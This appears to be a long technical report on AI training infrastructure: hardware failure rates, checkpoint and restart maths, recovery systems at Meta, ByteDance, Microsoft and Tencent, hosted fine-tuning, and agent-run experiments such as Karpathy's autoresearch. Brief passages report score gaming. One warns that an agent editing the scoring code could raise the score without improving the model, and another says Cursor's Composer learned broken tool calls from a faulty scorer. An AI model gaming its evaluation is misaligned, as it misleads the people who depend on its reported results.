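Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3 per cent of machines break each week in a cluster of the newest hardware. At that rate, Solar Open's 63 machines would have had about 15 failures in 55 days. Lablup's broader count of failure events for that period was 17. Imbue also found that a few machines fail repeatedly until properly repaired. The same was true of Solar Open, where two machines accounted for five of the ten failures with error codes. Imbue recommends 10 to 20 per cent more machines than a run needs, which would have given Solar Open 6 to 12 spares instead of three.

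Two other clusters give an idea of the total time. *How the record breaking cloud native AI supercomputer was built*, from the cloud company CoreWeave, describes one of the first H100 training clusters. CoreWeave began building it in earnest in January and ran a public benchmark on more than 3,500 of its GPUs in June. More recently, a German project trained the model Soofi S on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the site went into operation in February 2026 and the training run, on up to 512 B200 GPUs, began on 24 March.

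| Work | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of building to a benchmark on more than 3,500 H100s | About five months | CoreWeave |
| From the opening of the Munich site to the start of the Soofi S run | 24 to 51 days | *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* |
| Basic GPU tests on a new machine | A couple of hours for most faults to appear | Imbue |
| Full-load test of the whole network | About a day | Imbue |
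| Bandwidth test of the network cards | About 15 minutes | Imbue |
| Test for random stalls across several machines | 12 to 24 hours | Imbue |

CoreWeave's period includes building the cluster, while the Munich period starts after the site began operating. Neither shows how long it takes to secure a site, electricity and chips.

The individual tests take only a few days in total. Much of the remaining time goes to repairs, replacement parts and repeated tests, so faster diagnosis would save only a limited amount of time. An agent could probably have spotted Imbue's wiring error by checking the plan before anyone laid the cables, but someone would still have had to reseat the cables in a quarter of the machines.

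Training can also be slow on a working cluster. The Soofi S run lasted 50 days and used about 253,000 GPU-hours, which all 512 GPUs running continuously would have supplied in about 21 days. The project must therefore have used fewer GPUs or paused training for much of the run.

### Training through a hosted service

A developer who only wants to fine-tune an existing model can avoid nearly all of this work. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers train open models on the company's machines. The company said at launch that it would handle scheduling, allocating machines and recovering from failures, while customers controlled the data and the training method. It opened the service to everyone in December 2025, with models of up to a trillion weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*.

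Customers write a program that controls the training through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four basic functions:

- `sample` makes the model generate text.
- `forward_backward` computes the gradient for a batch of examples.
- `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the weights.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint.

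For reinforcement learning, the customer's program calls the first three in a loop and scores the model's answers itself. It also selects what to train on, while the provider chooses which GPUs run the computation.

Tinker trains LoRA adapters, so customers who choose the same base model can share copies of it and the machines they run on. Thinking Machines Lab says this lowers costs. A customer can start a small run without reserving GPUs for it, and can switch to a larger model by editing one line of code.

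An agent can use such a service as easily as a person can, since both send the same requests. The company publishes instructions for coding agents alongside its training recipes. The Chinese press report *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how the company's model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B by itself. Inkling wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected errors, which took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426. According to the company, the training lowered Qwen's prediction error on unseen data by about 15 per cent. The company was demonstrating its own product, but the time and cost show how little a small training job now requires once the machines are running.

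A hosted service obtains the compute (step three of the seven-step training cycle described earlier) and does much of the repair work in step five. The customer or its agent still does the rest, including watching the loss. A restart by the provider will not fix a badly designed reward or faulty data.

The provider's staff still do the infrastructure work behind the API. During Tinker's first year, they improved the software that diagnoses errors, reduced infrastructure failures and moved the service to newer GPUs twice. The company says that the moves caused no downtime and that its software updates never pause customers' runs, but it publishes nothing like Lablup's failure records to support these claims. If they are accurate, customers would hardly notice the kind of work that occupied five organisations in Korea.

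The service does not make a Solar Open-sized pretraining run easy. Upstage trained all the weights of a new model, which occupied 480 GPUs for months and left little capacity to share with other customers. Upstage did not own the data centre, and SK Telecom operated the cloud for it, but Upstage's engineers still had to rewrite the data loading and nearly double the program's speed. Developers who rent a whole cluster avoid having to build one, but they still face many of the problems that appear only at full size.

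### Renting machines and adding new ones

Renting GPUs through an API can take minutes, because the GPUs are already installed and the provider only has to assign the work to a machine. Tinker also shifts machines automatically between base models as demand changes, so customers do not have to queue. But none of this adds GPUs, so if agents made training so easy that every customer wanted ten times as many runs, the provider would soon run out of idle machines.

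It would then have to add machines, which means repeating every step from site and power to burn-in. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab agreed with Nvidia to deploy a gigawatt of computing capacity based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. If each GPU needed two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt would power about 500,000 GPUs, or roughly a thousand clusters the size of Solar Open's.

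Developers can order machines long before they need them and use one cluster for many training runs, so the months of construction do not lengthen every training cycle. Construction time matters most when a developer wants to train a larger model than its existing clusters can handle, or to run many more experiments at once than it planned for.

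## Recovering from failed runs at Meta and ByteDance

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs, about 34 times as many as Solar Open used. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the run stopped 466 times in 54 days of pretraining. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, for example to upgrade firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected and came about once every three hours:

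| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 |
| Other parts of a machine, such as network cards, drives and power supplies | 21 |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 |

Meta also lists percentages, but some do not match its counts. The largest entry, 148 faulty GPUs, is 35 per cent of 419, but the paper gives 30.1 per cent.

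Despite these failures, Meta reports an effective training time (the share of a run's elapsed time in which the cluster makes useful training progress) of more than 90 per cent. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three needed significant manual work to keep the run going. Technicians would still have had to repair the broken machines, and engineers had to write the recovery software.

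Much of that software helps engineers find the faulty machine. When a GPU or its connection fails, the other GPUs often wait for data without producing an error code. Meta's software recorded every exchange between GPUs, so engineers could see which one had stalled. Another tool ranked suspiciously slow exchanges, and engineers usually found the slow GPU after checking the top few.

Smaller teams did more of this by hand. The K2 team trained a model with 65 billion weights on 480 GPUs and had hardware trouble almost every week. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the team kept four spare machines, swapped one in after each failure and relaunched the run from the last checkpoint. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a new cluster on which someone had to submit a new job after every interruption. After the cluster opened to other users, each new job also had to wait until enough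 machines were free. People can restart a run by hand once a week, but Llama 3 had nearly eight unexpected stops a day.

### What checkpoints and restarts cost

Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a failure destroys, but training slows down while the cluster saves them. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*, an analysis by a research institute that studies trends in AI, works out the best compromise. It uses these quantities:

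- c is the training time lost in saving one checkpoint.
- t is the time between checkpoints.
- g is the number of GPUs.
- λ is the failure rate of one GPU, in failures per hour.
- L(t) is the share of time lost.

Saving costs c in every interval of length t, or a share of c/t. The cluster as a whole fails gλ times an hour. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys t/2 of work. Adding the two losses gives

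L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(gλ))

At this interval the two terms are equal and add up to √(2cgλ). If c and λ stay the same, a cluster with four times as many GPUs therefore loses twice as large a share of its time.

For Llama 3, Epoch AI assumes that a checkpoint stores each weight and two running averages that the training program needs, at four bytes per number. The checkpoint is then 4,860 gigabytes, which Meta's storage could write in 2.43 seconds. The 419 failures amount to about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. On these figures, the best interval between checkpoints is just under four minutes, and the run would lose 2.1 per cent of its time to saving checkpoints and redoing work after failures.

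This calculation leaves out the restart itself. After a failure, the cluster has to replace the faulty machine, reconnect its GPUs and load the checkpoint. If this takes a time r, the full loss is

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2 + gλr

The best interval stays the same because the new term does not contain t. But the new term grows in direct proportion to the number of GPUs, so it soon outweighs the other two. The table assumes a restart of ten minutes and the same 2.43 seconds per checkpoint throughout:

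| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per failure | 50,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Best checkpoint interval | 3.9 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Lost to saving and repeated work | 2.1% | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Lost to restarts | 5.5% | 33% | 56% |

The first column adds up to a loss of 7.6 per cent, which fits Meta's report of more than 90 per cent effective training time. This check is rough because Meta did not publish how long Llama 3's restarts took.

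The last column uses the failure rate that Meta expects at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that restarting a whole cluster of that size takes up to ten minutes. They put the time between failures at 18 minutes, so a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time. Their loss of 56 per cent is higher than the 33 per cent in the middle column only because they assume more frequent failures.

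Their figure may be too pessimistic. Meta recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers on an earlier job with about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, if each server holds eight GPUs, as Solar Open's did, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about once every 50 minutes, and restarts would take 20 per cent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain why they expect nearly three times as many failures, although a new cluster spread over several buildings may well be less reliable.

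Failure rates vary widely between clusters, so assuming another project's rate is risky. Solar Open's training ended abnormally about once every 27,000 GPU-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, or about one failure per 8,000 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's rate, a job of that size would average two days between failures.

Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It places the limit where saving a checkpoint takes as long as the average time between failures. That would happen at about 70 million GPUs with Llama 3's storage, or about 560 million if each GPU copied its data into other GPUs' memory. But a cluster of a million GPUs would already have a failure every three minutes, and Epoch AI estimates that reading a checkpoint back from storage takes about five minutes. If every failure stopped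 the whole cluster for that long, training would make no progress. The conclusion therefore depends on much faster recovery, which Epoch AI proposes to achieve by reading from other GPUs' memory and keeping idle machines ready. Meta's engineers instead stopped only part of the cluster.

### Letting one part of the cluster fail

Meta's engineers had already worked hard to shorten full restarts, and some steps still took longer as the cluster grew:

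1. Finding replacement GPUs took up to five minutes if the scheduler restarted the whole job, and much less if spare machines were waiting.
2. Reconnecting all the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
3. Starting the program and loading the checkpoint took about the same time at every size.
4. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for an ordinary step, because the program had to load data in advance and compile code.

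The new method divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs. Each replica holds a complete copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others after every step. The six groups in Solar Open's cluster did the same with fewer GPUs per group, but a single failure there still stopped every group.

When a GPU fails in Meta's system, only its replica goes offline:

1. The other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for the missing gradients and then drop the failed replica.
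2. Each remaining replica checks whether all its own GPUs have finished exchanging gradients. If they have, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. Training continues on the remaining replicas, with slightly less data in each step.
4. In the background, the system replaces the faulty machine and rebuilds the failed replica.
5. The rebuilt replica copies the current weights from the memory of the others and rejoins.

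During the last step, the other replicas keep training while the rebuilt one copies their weights, so its copy could always be out of date. Salpekar and colleagues avoid this by having the rebuilt replica contribute a gradient of zero. Suppose the others are working on step 100. The rebuilt replica loads the weights from the end of step 99, adds zeros to the sum of gradients and receives the same total as the others. It then applies the same update to the same weights, so all replicas begin step 101 with identical weights.

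The engineers tried this once at full scale, on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings. They divided the GPUs into 12 replicas and shut one down. Training stalled for about three minutes, continued on 11 replicas, and stalled for another 100 seconds when the twelfth rejoined. Software that smooths the cluster's power use caused 45 seconds of the first stall, and a bug caused another 45 seconds. The team had since worked out a remedy for each but had not yet repeated the test. With both remedies, the two stalls should total about three minutes.

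The published improvement from 44 to 80 per cent relies on this expected figure. In every 18 minutes, the full cluster trains for eight. Repairing the replica takes ten minutes, of which three are a complete stall and seven are training with 11 of the 12 replicas:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 0.80

With the stalls the team actually measured, the result is about 72 per cent. The new method's advantage also shrinks if failures are rarer. At one failure every 50 minutes, it would reach 93 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for full restarts.

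Losing a replica changes how much data each step uses, which could in principle harm the model. The team tested this on 256 GPUs with models that use 3 billion weights for each token, trained on 500 billion tokens. They removed up to three replicas at once, for as long as 4,000 steps. The loss and the scores on coding problems fluctuated for a while but ended up indistinguishable from those of an undisturbed run. Lowering the learning rate slightly while replicas were missing reduced the fluctuations. The full-size test, on a model with several trillion weights, was too short to show whether the model also recovers at that scale.

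Meta could rarely reserve 100,000 GPUs for testing, so its engineers also built an emulator that runs the training program on ordinary processors and skips the real calculations. The emulator showed that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The team cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPU cluster was ready, and agreement also took 0.7 seconds on the real cluster. Some of the faults that Lablup thought only a full-size run could reveal may therefore show up in cheaper tests, including ones that an agent could run. The emulator cannot find faults in code that runs on the GPUs themselves.

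### How ByteDance isolates suspect machines

Engineers can also save time by restarting a failed run before they know exactly what went wrong. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, removes any machine that looks faulty and leaves the diagnosis for later. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports that the system identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. An explicit failure gives a clear sign, such as an error message. In an implicit failure, the run hangs, slows down or produces strange numbers with no clear sign of the cause. The figures cover the company's whole platform, which ran 778,135 language-model jobs in that period.

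ByteRobust goes through a series of responses, starting with the quickest:

1. Monitoring software checks the network, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds, and removes a machine that has a clear fault.
2. If a run crashes without an obvious culprit, the system tests the GPUs and the connections between them.
3. If the tests find nothing, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the run.
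4. If the run fails again, it undoes the latest changes to the training code.
5. If that does not help either, it finds the faulty machine by regrouping, as Imbue did, and runs a reduced version of the job on each group.

Simple responses resolve most failures. In 19 jobs that each used at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after a live check resolved 32.5 per cent of failures, restarting resolved 22.7 per cent, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent needed the group tests.

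The fourth response exists because engineers keep changing the program during runs that last for months. The platform recorded 9,582 restarts in three months for code or data changes alone. A bad change can cause the same errors as broken hardware. Of 62 memory-access errors in one month's largest jobs, 41 came from the code and 21 from the infrastructure, so software that attributed every such error to the infrastructure would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

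Hangs need a different approach because every GPU is waiting and nothing appears in the logs. ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions the process is running. Most healthy machines have identical traces, so the system finds the machines whose traces differ and removes the entire group of connected machines they belong to. In a 9,600-GPU job, this usually means removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Removing the healthy ones wastes far less computing time than leaving all 9,600 GPUs idle during an investigation. After one hang, the system removed six machines, and several days of background tests showed that two of them had defective processor cores.

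ByteDance shortens the restart as well. ByteRobust keeps a few tested machines on standby, with the number based on past failure rates (four for a job on 1,024 machines). When engineers change the code, the system updates the program on the machines already in use. This took 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, compared with 768 seconds for resubmitting the job. Changes that are not urgent wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, so that they can be applied during the same stop. ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint after every training step by copying it to the memory of other machines, which slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. This almost eliminates the repeated work in the checkpoint formula, so most of the remaining lost time comes from finding the fault and restarting.

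In ByteDance's three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, effective training time peaked at 97 per cent. It fell later when engineers introduced new code for long texts. The run had 175 incidents, 20 of which were planned changes to code or data. The rest occurred roughly once every 14 hours, far less often than in Meta's Llama 3 run, so ByteDance's higher percentage does not show that it recovered faster than Meta.

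Effective training time also doesn't measure how efficiently the GPUs are used while they train. During that run, ByteDance's engineers increased the useful computation per GPU by 25 per cent through changes to the code. In a second, one-month run, they increased it by 58 per cent. Removing the last few per cent of lost time would have gained much less. Engineers therefore still have much of their work to do even with automatic recovery, and their code changes cause some of the failures it handles.

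### Faults that a restart does not cure

A restart helps when the last checkpoint is sound and the cause of the failure is gone. A loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, may recur after a restart because it can come from a bad batch of data or unsuitable training settings. Engineers may have to skip the batch or change a setting such as the learning rate. Meta reports that the Llama 3 run had few loss spikes and that none required intervention.

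Silent data corruption is harder to deal with. A damaged GPU calculates a wrong number and reports no error. When the GPUs combine their gradients, the mistake spreads to every copy of the model, which hides where it started. If the program saves a checkpoint before anyone notices, a restart loads the corrupted weights, and the damaged GPU may still be in the cluster.

Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption. On the later 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical faults, and engineers traced all of them to seven machines. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers looked up which machine held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

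ByteDance's ByteRobust system needed an average of 71 minutes to recover from invalid values in the calculations, compared with ten seconds for a GPU memory error. Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70 per cent of the silent corruption in ByteDance's clusters. Meta and ByteDance therefore also run identical calculations repeatedly or on several machines and check for different answers. These tests take machines away from training and can miss damaged GPUs that fail only on particular inputs.

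Errors in the design of a run can go unnoticed for even longer. In *SIGMA* (2025), Microsoft Research describes one software bug and two design errors that its engineers met while preparing to train a model with 200 billion weights on a new type of AI processor:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training time wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the gradient calculation of the attention layers | 4 days | 0.03 days |
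| Unsuitable settings, including weight decay | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Poorly chosen starting weights in part of each layer | 14 days | 15 days |

In one run with a design error, the loss looked normal for about 25,000 steps and then shot up. Smaller models had trained without trouble, so a small trial would not have exposed the error. The spike did not require a hardware failure, and restarting the run would not have removed the error. A standard measure of effective training time would have counted the 15 wasted days as productive until somebody found the error.

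Before each training session, Microsoft's engineers now run every component of the model on both the new processors and established ones, and check whether the results match after ten training steps. They also looked in the weights for early signs of collapse. In several successful open models, the average size of the weights generally increased from the first layers to the last, while in the collapsed model it dipped in the middle. Such a dip could give an early warning, but one failed model is little evidence that the sign is reliable.

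Reinforcement learning adds ways to fail because the system also has to generate attempts and score them. A pretraining run usually stops when one machine drops out, but a reinforcement learning run could in principle continue without a machine that only generates attempts, losing just the attempts in progress. A faulty scorer is more dangerous, since training continues and the reward may rise. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls this way, and no hardware test or restart would have helped. Training on attempts from a much older version of the model can also make a run collapse, as happened with one method in the CLaaS experiments.

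### What AI systems diagnose and what engineers confirm

Meta and ByteDance find faulty machines mainly with fixed rules and statistics, which already locate faults well. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 hangs in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and their tool identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Rules are less useful for diagnosing new faults or explaining why a fault happened.

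Microsoft uses a language model to handle unfamiliar faults. Its cluster of up to 2,144 new processors had 5.5 disruptions a day at first, many without a documented error code. When a job slows down or stops, the system first applies its rules for known faults. If none fits, an AI agent compares measurements from different machines, proposes a cause and looks for more evidence until it traces the problem to one machine. The system then isolates that machine and restarts the job. A second agent writes a rule for the new fault, tests it on past data and adds it to the existing rules, so that the next case needs no investigation.

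Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures from which jobs recovered automatically rose from 43 to 98 per cent, and the average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. Most of the improvement came by April, when Microsoft introduced rule-based automatic recovery. That month the share was 87.5 per cent and the average recovery took 22 minutes. These figures do not separate the agents' contribution from that of the rules.

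Language-model agents also helped Microsoft's engineers explain uneven training speed by identifying two causes the engineers had not known about. Data left in memory by earlier jobs was interrupting new ones, and Python, the programming language of the training code, was clearing unused memory at different times on different machines. The engineers changed the program to clear both the leftover data and the unused memory on a schedule. The agents were much less useful for the design errors above, because they look for a machine that behaves differently from the rest, and a poor choice of starting weights affects every machine alike.

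*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's system for finding slow machines. In one job on 4,096 GPUs, slow steps wasted 7 per cent of the computing time without producing a single error message. The system compares the durations of whole steps, of phases within a step, and of individual GPU operations. These automatic comparisons are statistical and use no language model. They slow training by less than 2 per cent and narrow the search from more than 10,000 GPUs to fewer than ten. People then complete the diagnosis.

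Engineers then examine a detailed timeline for those few GPUs and confirm the cause. This is hard to automate because the symptom often appears on machines that are working properly. When one GPU computes slowly, the others wait for its results, and the records show their wait as slow communication.

Repairs still depend on people and spare parts. When Microsoft's system finds a hardware fault it cannot fix, it files a repair request with the diagnostic data, and the data-centre team's software takes the machine out of service. The system tests the replacement before giving it any work. By July 2025, automation had cut the average time to detect a faulty machine and validate its replacement from 56 hours to about five. That figure assumes a replacement is available immediately, but the actual wait depends mainly on how soon the faulty processors can be serviced.

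## An agent that tunes training code overnight: Karpathy's autoresearch

An agent can run training experiments without this repair work if each one fits on a single machine and ends within minutes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small open-source program for this, in March 2026. A month earlier, he had thought agents could not yet optimise his training code, according to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026).

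### The loop

As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, explains, only three files matter. `prepare.py` loads the data and computes the score, and nobody changes it during the experiments. `train.py` contains the model and the training loop, and only the agent edits it. `program.md` holds the instructions, which a person writes in ordinary English. The agent then works through a cycle:

1. It chooses a change, such as a different learning rate or an extra layer, and edits `train.py`.
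2. The script trains a new model from random weights for five minutes.
3. The agent reads the model's score on validation text, which the model did not see in training.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. It starts again without asking anyone.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The training is self-directed but not continual, because the agent throws away each model's weights and carries only the code over to the next experiment.

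The agent must not edit the scoring code, because doing so could raise the score without improving the model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test for other agents, also forbids changes to the time limit, the validation data and the installed software.

The score is the number of bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

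The total loss is the sum of −log P over all tokens in the validation text. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. Suppose a text of 4,000 bytes has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.8. The score is 2,800 / (0.693 × 4,000), or about 1.01 bits per byte. A larger vocabulary might split the same text into 800 longer tokens with an average loss of 3.5. The loss per token is higher, but the total and the score stay the same, so the score allows a fair comparison between vocabularies.

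VentureBeat reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in one overnight session and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. That is a 2.8 per cent improvement.

The time limit also affects which changes succeed. A change that makes each step faster can succeed by fitting more steps into five minutes, even if the model learns slightly less from each one. In *AutoScientists* (2026), where a team of agents worked on the same task, some of the seven accepted improvements worked this way. The best code may therefore differ between GPUs, and Karpathy warns that people can't compare scores from different machines.

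### The two-day run

Karpathy then let an agent work for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his larger training project. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He applied them all to a 24-layer model and measured how long eight H100 GPUs needed to train it to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. The time fell by 10.9 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

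Most of the saving came from needing less text. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy cut the training data from 9.5 to 8.7 tokens per weight, or 8.4 per cent. If the model kept the same number of weights, faster processing saved about another 3 per cent.

Five-minute runs on one GPU would allow only 576 trials in 48 hours, fewer than the 700 in this session. But the session used a private version of autoresearch. It was probably the "bigger cousin" that Karpathy describes in a passage reproduced by Garry's List, which ran on eight H100s and had by then tried 276 changes and kept 29. The *nanochat* documentation estimates about five minutes for a 12-layer run on eight GPUs, which would again allow only 576 trials. That estimate is rough, and the same page still gives three hours for a GPT-2 run that by then took two. Karpathy's notes about the record don't give the length of each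 trial, but 700 would fit into 48 hours if each took 4.1 minutes, and trials that crashed early would have left time for more.

The agent's gains look smaller beside the other records that nanochat set that year:

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours to GPT-2 quality | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First version on the leaderboard | 3.04 | – |
| 2 February | Less precise, faster arithmetic | 2.91 | 4% |
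| 5 February | Larger batches | 2.76 | 5% |
| 3 March | Different training data | 2.02 | 27% |
| 9 March | Agent's first set of changes | 1.80 | 11% |
| 14 March | Agent's second set of changes | 1.65 | 8% |

The largest saving came from a new training dataset, which a user called ddudek suggested after Karpathy had tried several others without success. The public version of autoresearch could not have found this improvement, because its agent is not allowed to change the data.

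### Choosing the best of 700 trials

Two runs of the same code usually end with slightly different scores, because the starting weights may differ and GPUs do not always round numbers the same way. An agent that tries many changes will therefore find some that look good only by chance.

Suppose all 700 changes were useless and their scores varied randomly around the original score, following a normal distribution. A score more than three standard deviations better than the original comes up about once in 740 trials, so the luckiest of the 700 would typically score about three standard deviations better. A researcher who had run only that trial would find the result convincing.

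The public program's rule also lets useless changes build up. If none of the changes has any effect, the second score has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. Counting the original score and 700 trials, the expected number of changes kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6

Twenty is well above six, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result of the two-day run, but several of the retained changes may have no effect.

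In one public session, the last "improvement" the agent kept was a change of random seed from 42 to 137, as a reader pointed out in the launch discussion that simonpure started on Hacker News, a technology forum. The seed only sets the random numbers that a run uses. Discussing a later session, Karpathy called such results fragile, noting that seed 137 had not helped there and that an earlier gain from a 5 per cent learning-rate warm-up had not reproduced.

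Repeating a run with other seeds exposes a lucky result, but not whether a change helps only with this validation text, this model size or five-minute runs. Karpathy's test on the 24-layer model addresses most of these doubts. He trained it five times with the new code and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2571 for seven runs of the previous version, which used more training data. Those seven scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, and three fell short of GPT-2's, so a single run would have been weak evidence. If the new runs varied as much as the old ones, the difference between the averages is nearly four standard errors.

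This is good evidence because Karpathy tested one set of changes on a new model instead of picking the best of 700 results on that model. CORE is also a different measure from the score the agent had been optimising. But he tested the 20 changes together, so the result does not show which of them were useful.

One successful transfer also does not mean that the next will work. Nanochat's original batch size suited a 12-layer model, but Karpathy found that a 26-layer model did better with twice as much text per batch. An agent that tested only the smaller model would have kept the wrong setting for the larger one. Similarly, a reader discussing *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), an article on SkyPilot's company blog, worried that a change may speed up learning in the first five minutes but stop the model from improving later.

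### Tuning or research

Many of the agent's early gains came from adjusting existing settings, so several readers asked whether it did anything that older methods could not. One critic argued that Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next settings, would have found most of the changes much faster.

Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any part of the code, narrow down a setting step by step instead of testing a whole grid of values, and work without a person setting up the search. He conceded that, without further prompting, the models mostly tuned settings and seemed "cagy" and "scared" when given open-ended problems. Neither side cited a direct comparison of the two methods.

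The second set of changes supports Karpathy's argument better. He told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model as quickly as possible. The agent then wrote new parts for the network, including an extra connection between layers, and some of them helped. The time needed to reach GPT-2 quality fell to 1.65 hours, a result RepoPilot dates to 14 March. A search over a fixed list of settings could not have produced these new parts, but the agent took the ideas from other people's work, at Karpathy's direction.

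Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt in May. The company let Codex, using GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on one track of that competition, where the goal was to reach a fixed loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents could change the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and related settings. Their roughly 10,000 runs used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

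The agents depended heavily on people. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but also to correct broken rules and restart stalled work. In its first session, Claude Code stopped by itself and was idle for about 22 hours. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

The agents also rarely removed anything they had added. When the company had them take out components one at a time, Claude Code's record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components had been making it worse. An agent that keeps every apparent gain also needs to test removing what it has added.

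Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later test of 18 models in 153 runs, this time without internet access. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and started from code that needed 3,290 steps. The best model, Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap to a claimed human record of 2,600. No agent produced a fundamentally new method.

Here a new record counted only if the average loss over eight runs with fixed seeds was slightly below the target. With that margin, a worthless change had about a one in a thousand chance of passing. The rule protects a single claim better than a long series, because an agent that submitted 100 worthless changes would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

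Bad luck can also hide a useful change. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one poor run or after their own bug spoiled the test. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the code had changed. In 42 runs, the agents discovered that the same code with the same seed still gave slightly different results. These differences were much smaller than those between seeds, so the agents could detect smaller improvements by comparing two versions on the same seed.

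According to a post by CLS (2026), the company Recursive said in June 2026 that its internal system had achieved the best results on both nanochat and the NanoGPT competition. Recursive described these results as preliminary.

### Why the loop is fast, and what changes at scale

Autoresearch is fast mainly because each trial is short and a program scores it immediately. The same approach works on ordinary software if a program can measure the result. Willison (2026) describes how Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch to make the company's template engine 53 per cent faster.

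Hardware failures hardly matter in such small experiments. Completing 700 five-minute runs on eight GPUs takes about 467 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's failure rate of one per 50,000 GPU-hours, the chance of a failure in all that time would be about 1 per cent. At nanochat's assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, two days on eight GPUs cost about $1,150, not counting the cost of running the agent.

Adding machines or agents speeds up the search less than proportionally. SkyPilot gave an agent 16 GPUs, which let it test a dozen changes at once. A reader calculated from the company's results that this agent reached the same score eight times as fast as an agent with one GPU, so each of the 16 GPUs contributed half as much as the single GPU. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) found that teams of agents improved the code more slowly at first, because discussing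 ideas left them time for fewer runs.

The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports Karpathy's advice that researchers should remove themselves from the loop wherever an objective measure exists. In his own project, people still chose the data and the goal and wrote the instructions. A faster version submitted to nanochat may still be turned down if it makes the code too complicated.

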